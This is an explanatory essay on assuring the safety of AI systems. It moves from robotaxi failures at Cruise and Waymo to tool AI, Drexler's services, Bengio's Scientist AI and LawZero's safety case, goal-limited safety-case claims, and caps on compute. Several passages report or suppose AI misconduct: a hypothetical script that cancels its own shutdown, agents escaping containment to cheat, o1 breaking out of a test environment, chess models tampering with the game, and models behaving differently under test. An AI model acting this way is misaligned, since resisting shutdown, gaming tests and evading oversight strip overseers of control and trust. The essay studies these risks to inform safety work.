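When a driverless car can't or shouldn't continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stationary state in which a crash is as unlikely as the car can make it. A Level 4 car has to do this without human help. Cars usually pull over to the kerb, since a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that fails into a "safe or minimum loss state". "Minimum loss" suits a car better, because no place on a busy road is entirely safe.

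On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. Clearing the lane is the right response to a side collision, but here it would have been safest to stay where the car had stopped. Instead, the car pulled over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

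California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business. Federal regulators found that Cruise had not fully reported the accident to them. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own failures can act only on what they disclose.

In December 2025, Waymo had trouble because many of its cars stopped at once. On Saturday the 20th, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

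The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive each minute, for example, then after 20 minutes 1,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes ten minutes to reach the front. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks had also failed. That would have made it harder for cars and staff to communicate.

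Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a post at Stanford CIS, a law school research centre. To clear such a jam, somebody has to decide which car moves first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then updated the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

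Each halted car was doing roughly what a cautious designer would want. But the designers also had to plan for many cars stopping at once, much as reactor operators have to plan for the heat that remains after a shutdown. Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake or a fire, when fire engines and people trying to leave would need the streets.

### Barred from the freeway

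In May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to correct the fault, and began gradually resuming the rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

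On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It stopped driverless freeway rides in every state but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

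The cars' operational design domain included freeways but not closed lanes. The cars had to detect that limit themselves, and they failed to detect that they had crossed it. The safety record counts only crashes, so these incidents would not have appeared in it.

The car that tried to pass the police may not have recognised what the patrol cars were doing, which is a simpler explanation than that it was resisting control. A goal-directed system that doesn't recognise an order to stop will treat the people giving the order as obstacles on the way to its destination and steer around them, even if it has no wish to stay in motion.

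### What assurance would require

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers justify trust in a system such as an aircraft's autopilot. The engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, and list the hazards. Next they write safety requirements and check that these cover every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. Finally they assemble an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

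In modern aviation, the two men say, no accident has come from a failure to verify the finished system. The errors were in the requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The San Francisco power cut seems to fit this pattern, since the cars had a rule for a dark signal but the plan did not provide for thousands at once.

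Learned software is also hard to verify, because verification depends on understanding how the system works, and nobody understands a trained network well enough. Developers test it from outside instead, which in Bloomfield and Rushby's judgement gives "very low confidence". The aviation standard they cite is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 14 million hours. Even if there had been no catastrophic failures in that time, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 4.5 million hours, which is some 200 times the rate the standard allows.

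Nobody holds cars to the standard of airliners. But Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. Reimer also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes makes its cars about 20 times safer by that measure.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not assess any robotaxi, but judging by the public evidence, Waymo only partly meets their standard. Waymo rightly writes a safety case and reviews each software release before putting it on the road, and it says its crash statistics are not meant to show that the cars are safe enough. But safety cases for learned software still lack the strong verification that supports those for autopilots, and the incidents on Route 101 happened after Waymo thought it had corrected the same fault.

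### A written function, a place to stop and a revocable permit

The levers on driverless cars depend first on a function that somebody can write down. Driving is hard, but the job is the same every day, so engineers can describe the roads and list most of the hazards before a car goes out. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the makers of general-purpose models can't do this, because they don't know what their customers will use the models for. The work passes to the company that builds a product on the model, which knows the setting but usually has little insight into the model. A business that used such a model for one narrow job could regain some of the ability to plan for hazards by writing an operational design domain for that job.

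Driverless cars also need somewhere safe to stop. A kerb is usually close by, and a car that reaches it can wait for hours without harm. Some office work has no similarly safe stopping point. An AI agent halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new system may do more damage by halting than by finishing, unless its developers have built in points where it can safely pause.

Finally, a regulator has to be able to withdraw permission. The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It could do so within a week because Waymo needed the permit to operate at all, ran every car itself and could change the behaviour of the whole fleet at once. The failures had also happened in public view. The DMV could act on the danger without ending the service, by barring the cars from freeways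 and leaving them on other roads. Its order applied only in California, however, and the cars left freeways elsewhere only because Waymo chose to withdraw them.

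## Proposals for AI without goals or with a fixed function

Unlike a driverless car, general-purpose AI has no single job that its makers can describe in advance. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that have a wide range of abilities but are still easy to control. Holden Karnofsky and Yoshua Bengio proposed AI that pursues no goals, while Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work among many systems that each do a bounded job. Critics reply that agents are more useful, and that a few lines of code can turn a system without goals into an agent.

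### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligent agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his objection that the institute seemed to neglect a safer kind of AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no reason to trick anybody.

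Karnofsky called such a program a tool. Tools and agents both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. Programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in almost all modern software, and Karnofsky expected the same of general AI. For example, IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

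With tool AI, a person decides whether to carry out the AI's plan, so safety depends on that person's judgement. A driver who knows the city can spot a bad route, but few managers could spot the flaw in a 300-page plan for reorganising a hospital, especially if the summary left out the main drawback. The essayist Gwern Branwen adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. When OpenAI asked people to rate its models' answers, the raters easily fell for text that was fluent but wrong.

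A powerful planner may also find plans that nobody wanted. Branwen quotes Bostrom's warning that a tool's search could find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a less violent version. A tool looking for the best plan has to consider everything its owner could use, including the tool itself, which may be the owner's most capable resource. If a hospital asked how to shorten its waiting list, the tool might correctly recommend that the hospital let it run the bookings.

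### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had been too quick to picture advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He preferred to think of it as a collection of services that each perform a task, and called the full collection Comprehensive AI Services. Language translation is his example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe. A translation system may need to know a great deal about the world to choose the right word, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

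The collection can handle new tasks because one of its services develops new services. If a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan, the development service builds it, and people test the result and decide whether to use it. AI research can speed up in the same way, with AI tools helping to improve other AI tools, so no single agent has to rewrite itself. Drexler concluded that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value".

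Drexler thought that people could divide even a large planning job into bounded tasks. To design a bridge, one system could propose layouts, another could calculate the loads, and a third could check their work for mistakes, while engineers compared the results and chose a design. People can also check separate systems against each other, and Drexler considered collusion between such systems fragile and easy to disrupt.

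Drexler warned that services could help people build dangerous agents, and he wrote that services mitigate the problem of controlling such agents without solving it. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he described the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

AI companies have since taken a different route to generality, training one general-purpose model and building many products on it. To a customer, a translation app may look like one of Drexler's services, but the model behind it can also write software. Only the instructions and filters around the model keep the app's function narrow, and a user may get past them.

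### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, wants to keep goals out of the model. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. Bengio would rather build a system that has no reason to resist shutdown than train agents to accept it, as some researchers hope to do.

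Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI system needs three things to pose a risk of loss of control: intelligence, some means of acting on the world, and goals, meaning preferences for one outcome over another. A program that looks for tumours in scans has no such preference if it scores all its errors equally, but it leans towards reporting tumours if its makers count missed ones double. Removing any one of the three should prevent most kinds of loss of control. For extra safety, they propose both removing goals and restricting the system's actions to answering questions with probabilities.

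The result, called a Scientist AI, would model the whole world, including its operators and their off switch, without preferring any outcome. This is almost the reverse of AlphaZero, which has a goal but cannot represent anything beyond the board.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Simpler theories start with a higher probability. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely. The theories then gain or lose probability according to how well they explain the data.

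The inference machine answers a question by averaging over all the plausible theories. Suppose two equally probable theories explain everything known about a new drug, but one gives it a 20% chance of causing liver failure and the other gives it no chance. A model trained in the ordinary way may settle on either theory and answer 20% or 0%. The Scientist AI should answer 10%, which is high enough to make a doctor hesitate.

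### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical argument about the part of the system that answers questions, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the Predictor.

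Most text records what somebody said, so the Predictor's training data would contain "the manufacturer wrote that this kettle never leaks" rather than "this kettle never leaks". The Predictor then has to explain why the manufacturer wrote it. The kettle may be watertight, or the manufacturer may be exaggerating to sell more of them. An ordinary language model learns to write sentences like the manufacturer's and may pick up the motives behind them, whereas the Predictor should learn that people have such motives without adopting them.

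The training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that it never rewards a Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. For example, publishing a forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing this week could frighten customers into withdrawing their money and so make the bank fail. If developers rewarded forecasts for proving correct after publication, they would favour forecasts that cause what they predict. LawZero's method avoids this by training on a fixed set of data. Developers also must not choose between two trained versions by how well their published forecasts turned out. A business would find that rule hard to keep, because replacing an unpopular version with a more popular one is also a choice based on consequences.

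Software around the Predictor, called the guardrail, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a particular harm is with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. For example, if publishing a recipe would raise the chance of a poisoning from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold. A guardrail that allowed no more than a doubling of the odds would block the recipe.

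The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one too likely to cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

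The theorem is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan would usually require the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a consistent pattern. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards that pattern. The Go program KataGo gives some reason for doubt, since it misjudged a whole class of positions although nothing had rewarded it for this. A network can therefore make consistent mistakes without a hidden goal. It took an attacker to find and exploit KataGo's mistakes, and the safety case does not cover adversarial questions. It also excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

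By late 2026 LawZero had published much more theory than measurement. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, only proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The paper gives requirements for the software that would separate claims from facts, not a finished program. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Neither announcement gives test results for a working Scientist AI. The 2025 plan was to train the full system from scratch and, as a quicker project, to retrain an existing model as a guardrail.

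### How answers become actions

A system that only answers questions becomes part of an agent when somebody connects its answers to a program that acts on them. Suppose an office's shared disk is 96% full and the manager wants at least 20% of it free by midnight. A predictor cannot delete a file, so a programmer writes a short script:

1. Measure the free space, and finish if it is 20% or more.
2. List the commands that the computer could run next.
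3. For each command, ask the predictor how likely the disk is to be 20% free by midnight if the computer runs it now.
4. Run the command with the highest probability.
5. Return to step 1.

In the first round, the predictor might give 35% for emptying the trash folder and 50% for compressing old log files. The script compresses the logs, and free space rises from 4% to 11%. It is now 5:50 p.m., and an administrator has set the computer to end the script at 6. The predictor now gives 55% for emptying the trash and 70% for deleting the backups. It gives 85% for cancelling the 6 p.m. stop, because the script would then have six more hours to work, so the script cancels it.

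Each of those answers could be honest and accurate. The predictor has no preference about the disk, and the script is only five lines long, but together they form a goal-directed system. They resisted shutdown, although nobody had trained or told them to.

Branwen expects people to build such loops because having a person approve every step slows the work. If approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In the office example, a manager who took five minutes to approve a command that ran in one second would make the job about 300 times slower. People can also make the results worse. In chess played by a person and a program together, the person at first improved the play, but Branwen writes that from around 2007 more and more wins came from exploiting human mistakes.

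His other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a part fails. If she plans all her tests in advance, she needs about 1,000 parts, one for each degree. But if she chooses each temperature after seeing the last result, she can halve the remaining range every time and finish after ten tests. Similarly, AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves but became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never reached.

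Branwen also gives a short proof that agents can never do worse than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also compares only performance, so it does not show that an agent's extra performance is worth the risk.

The extra performance can involve influencing users, as an example from YouTube shows. Its engineers had a system that predicted the next video a person would watch, and they replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning to take account of later effects. The lead researcher called this the largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and explained that it could "lead the users toward a different state". Consequence-invariant training would rule out rewarding a system for such effects.

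### Replies to the objection

Bengio and colleagues described a similar loop in their 2025 paper, so they do not dispute that it works. They would add a guardrail that estimates how likely each action is to cause harm before the script carries it out. In the office example, the guardrail would probably block the command that deletes the backups. It would block the cancellation of the stop only if its designers had listed interference with a shutdown as a harm. Anyone who controls the script can also leave the guardrail out. The paper therefore calls for laws, treaties and security around the model, as well as technical measures.

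They have a better answer to the argument about data. A Scientist AI could estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal, and people could then run the most informative one. The engineer's rule of halving the range works this way and requires no preference about where the part fails. A system can therefore choose its data well without wanting anything to happen in the world. But people still have to run the experiments, and they have the same reason as the office manager to automate the work.

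Drexler replies that people can stay in charge without approving each step. They can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest part, much as stock exchanges set limits in advance and let software enforce them. He also expected competition to give companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. On routine work, companies have behaved more as Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are trying to make their models act as agents because customers want it. Drexler's narrower claim about strategic decisions may still prove right, since a company can let an agent write its software without letting it choose what the company should sell.

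Barak and Edelman similarly argue that most valuable work does not require long-term goals. Other people can judge the work of an architect or a software developer when it is finished, but nobody can judge a chief executive's strategy with confidence until it has played out, perhaps years later. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much advantage. The human executive could also have an AI adviser, provided that it explained its advice in terms people can check, for example that selling a product at a loss would gain market share.

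This argument supports the usefulness of such systems more strongly than their safety. Developers can grade a finished piece of work, so they can train a system to produce it. But the models that tampered with the game in Palisade's chess tests had no goal beyond winning that game. If Anyone Builds It describes another short task, in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. A short task limits how far ahead a system has reason to plan, but the system can still have reason to get around an obstacle. A script can also join many short tasks into a long project, as the office script would have done if it had run until midnight.

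### Taking one ability out of a general model

Developers have also tried to narrow the function of general-purpose models, usually by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and used automatic filters to remove text on dangerous biology. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

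The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this well for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards that developers add after the main training have seldom survived more than a few dozen such steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in their input, such as web search results.

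The Chinese company Moonshot had less success limiting its model's hacking skills. It removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

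The difference probably arises because hacking depends less on specialised facts. Programmers find security holes the same way they find ordinary bugs, by reading the code, working out how it would handle an unusual input, and trying that input. A company can delete every hacking manual from its data, but removing the ability to follow these steps would leave the model of little use as a programmer. Some knowledge of biological weapons is easier to separate, because few other tasks need it.

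It is also hard to show that a model has lost an ability. Testers can only report that they failed to bring it out, and a better prompt or a new tool may succeed. The difficulty grows once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone can then retrain the model on the missing material and the company cannot withdraw the copies.

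Building a narrow system from the start avoids some of these problems. Bengio and colleagues suggest training on a limited set of data, or distilling a narrow model from a general one by training it to copy the larger model's answers on one kind of task. Barak and Edelman similarly hope to extract useful short-term systems from more dangerous long-term ones. A hospital could use a distilled model to read scans without giving it the larger model's ability to write software. But the hospital would need another system for the next task, and general-purpose models are popular largely because customers can use one model for many tasks.

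### Claiming that a system is limited

A developer who relies on one of these limits should be able to argue for it in a safety case. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims used in such arguments. Two of these claims closely match the levers in this section. A system is "tool-use limited" if it can use only tools that people have approved or isolated. It is "goal-limited" if it has no lasting goals, cannot modify itself and does not start its own tasks outside a defined session.

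| | Tool-use limited | Goal-limited |
|---|---|---|
| What imposes the limit | Software outside the model | The model's own learned behaviour |
| Main evidence | Inspection of the permissions, proofs that they hold, attempts to break out | Tests in many situations, attempts to provoke goal-seeking, study of the model's internal workings |
| What could undermine it | An approved tool that can do too much, or a later change to the settings | Different behaviour during tests, or a goal supplied by other software |

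An engineer can check most of a tool-use claim without understanding the model. If the surrounding software rejects every command not on a list, it does not matter why the model produced the command. If that software is small enough, the engineer may be able to prove that no other command can get through. The developer also has to show that nobody will loosen the settings or steal the model and run it elsewhere.

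Goal-limited claims are much harder to support, because nobody can read a trained network's goals from its numbers. Suppose testers run 10,000 sessions and never see the model start a task of its own. They can say with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than about one session in 3,300. If customers ran a million sessions a day, that would still allow up to 300 cases daily. This bound holds only if the model behaves the same way for testers as for customers, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect a test and adjust to it. LawZero's theorem is an attempt to base a goal-limited claim on how developers train the model instead of on tests.

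Lee and colleagues give "cannot initiate tasks or alter parameters without explicit human instruction" as an example of a goal-limited claim. But a developer could meet that description with a lock outside the model, and the claim would then be about external controls. Lee and colleagues make this distinction for models that refuse dangerous requests, where they count a refusal by an outside filter as an external control. A safety case should specify whether the limit is inside or outside the model, because the two need different evidence.

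The office script shows why the choice matters. A claim that the predictor is goal-limited could be true, and the script would still cancel its own shutdown. A tool-use limit would have prevented this, since the manager could have allowed the script only two commands, one to compress logs and one to empty the trash. But that works because clearing a disk takes few commands. An agent that writes software must be able to run its own programs, and once the approved list includes that ability, a program can do almost anything the computer allows.

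## A cap on computing power as a physical limit for AI

An AI agent that can run its own programs still depends on a computer, so some people want governments to cap compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Compute is AI's closest equivalent to the pressure in a boiler, because people can measure it and more of it has usually produced a more capable model. But developers learn to do more with each operation every year, and nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous.

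### Why compute is the usual candidate

Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border in seconds, but computing power needs chips, buildings and electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the biggest sites draw nearly a gigawatt, roughly enough for a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build.

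Very few companies can make AI chips. Aguirre points out that one firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch them and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. He compares large amounts of compute, which require this scarce hardware, to enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no such bottleneck, but they are referring to its techniques, which are widely known.

Models trained with more compute also tend to score better on benchmarks, which is why Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. According to New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI used about 18 quintillion operations to train GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026, a fifty-million-fold increase in eight years.

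### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre proposes that governments forbid any AI output that took more than 10²⁷ operations to produce, counting both the model's training and its work on the answer. He would also forbid any AI system from running faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. By his estimate, about 1,000 H100s perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the speed cap equals roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would take 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, to reach the 10²⁷ limit.

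Colossus 2 could use up the computing allowed under the cap in about eight days at full theoretical speed, or in about three weeks at a more realistic 40%. The cap is therefore a legal limit, not a physical one like the length of a vacuum cleaner's cable. Governments could enforce it only because the necessary machines are few, large and hard to replace.

Aguirre gives little justification for the exact levels. When he published the proposal in March 2025, 10²⁷ was more compute than anyone had used to train a model, and he wrote that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower figure. He chose the cap mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. For less extreme systems he relies on licensing and stricter legal liability, because he doubts a compute limit would stop them unless it were quite low. GPT-6 Astra has since been trained with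 nearly 10²⁷, so adopting the cap now would keep the largest models at about their present size.

To verify the caps, Aguirre would use security features like those in mobile phones. Each chip would contain a secret key for signing messages. A regulator would license the chip to perform a certain number of operations, after which it would stop until a new licence arrived. The regulator could also check where the chip was by timing its replies. Light can travel 300 kilometres and back in two milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 300 kilometres. Each chip would also have a built-in list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster.

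The licence would be fail-safe, like a reactor's control rods, because the chip stops if a regular permission signal fails to arrive. Aguirre would require the licence for any tightly connected cluster that can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. He would start with an American order to pause training runs above the cap, followed within about a year by a register of all runs above 10²⁵ operations. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to raise or lower the caps.

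### The thresholds already in law

Existing laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties but do not limit how large a model may be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶, but the government later withdrew it.

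| Rule | Operations in training | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |
| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ | Nobody may train or run the model |

GPT-6 Astra's training compute is about 100 times the European threshold and 10 times the Californian one, and both laws would allow OpenAI to train a far larger model.

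Regulators would also need better data on training compute than the public has. Many developers do not disclose theirs, so when Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it relied partly on benchmark scores, looking for models that did as well as those known to be above that threshold. This is a sensible way to compile a list, but a regulator could not use it to enforce a cap, because an unusually efficient model would look like a violation.

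### How a fixed cap loosens

Steam at 100 pounds per square inch pushes as hard today as it did in 1850, but an arithmetic operation contributes more to a model's ability every year because developers keep finding better training methods and better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this change as both the drop in compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability and the gain in ability from a fixed amount of compute.

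*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a well-known Epoch AI estimate, alongside two similar ones, that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Three years contain 4.5 such periods, so the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2⁴·⁵, or about 23. A company that obeyed a cap of 10²⁷ operations for three years could then train a model that would take about 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations with today's methods.

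The cap would still make a large difference. The compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year, which comes to 125-fold over three years. Without a cap, the two trends together would multiply what developers can achieve by about 2,800 instead of 23. (Both numbers measure effective compute. A model with 23 times as much is not 23 times as clever.)

Other estimates differ widely. Anson Ho reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guesses that the computing power needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a fall of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research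 Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a fixed cap buys after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, same data and model size | 1.6-fold | 4 times as much |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 23 times |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 1,000 times |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 4,000 to 216,000 times |

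The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. Gundlach leaves out improvements in data, which Ho suspects account for most of the gains. MIRI looks at how little compute later developers need to match a leader they can learn from. The estimates also rest on poor data. A common method is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Each line has only a handful of models, and this has produced figures as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

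A cap might slow these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. In small experiments described by Ho, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older network at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If developers could not build larger models, they would get no more of this benefit. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³. Better data would still help under a cap.

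Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and admits that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Most of the estimates above show a decline at least that fast. He proposes that the international agency lower the cap over time. If the compute needed halved every eight months, the cap would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10²⁵ after three years to compensate, far below what OpenAI has already used for GPT-6 Astra.

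Inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters too, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes. If the size that needs permission started at 1,000 H100s and halved every eight months, it would be 44 after three years. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, it would be a single chip. Epoch AI also finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so even at the slower rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $1.3 million in three years.

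### Longer reasoning and copying

A developer can also improve a model's answers without further training by letting it work longer on each problem, as KataGo does when it searches more positions. Language models also improve when they reason for longer, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. A cap on training alone would leave part of this gain unrestricted.

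Aguirre's rules cover the computation used to run a model in principle, because he counts the work done on an answer and limits running speed. But operations per second don't measure other features that make chips useful, such as memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On those figures, each operation per second supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so a fixed speed cap would also allow more agent work.

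Distillation weakens a training cap differently, because a model that copies another's answers needs much less training of its own. In an early example from Ho, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Aguirre would add the teacher's compute to the student's total. That closes the loophole in principle, but an inspector who sees only a small training run may not know where the data came from. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead, so it is a bigger threat to the monitoring of small clusters than to the cap on the largest models.

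### What happens when chips run short

US export rules have kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese companies for years, but those companies could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restricts chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which chips might be diverted. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around the older rules.

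Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI, another Chinese company, had planned to release its next flagship model in November. One source said that American companies' defences against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027.

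These forecasts are plausible, though they come from unnamed people and were made within days of the rule. Chinese hardware could not quickly fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Even so, Moonshot expects its work to be delayed rather than ended. Z.AI released a smaller model that month, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

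The Chinese case is stronger evidence for limiting the supply of chips than for Aguirre's caps. A company that is short of chips has to cut back on experiments and on its final training run. Aguirre's training cap applies to each model separately, so the owner of Colossus 2 could still train a new model at the limit every few weeks. The owner could also use the spare capacity to look for more efficient methods, which would weaken the cap faster.

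### Objections to a cap

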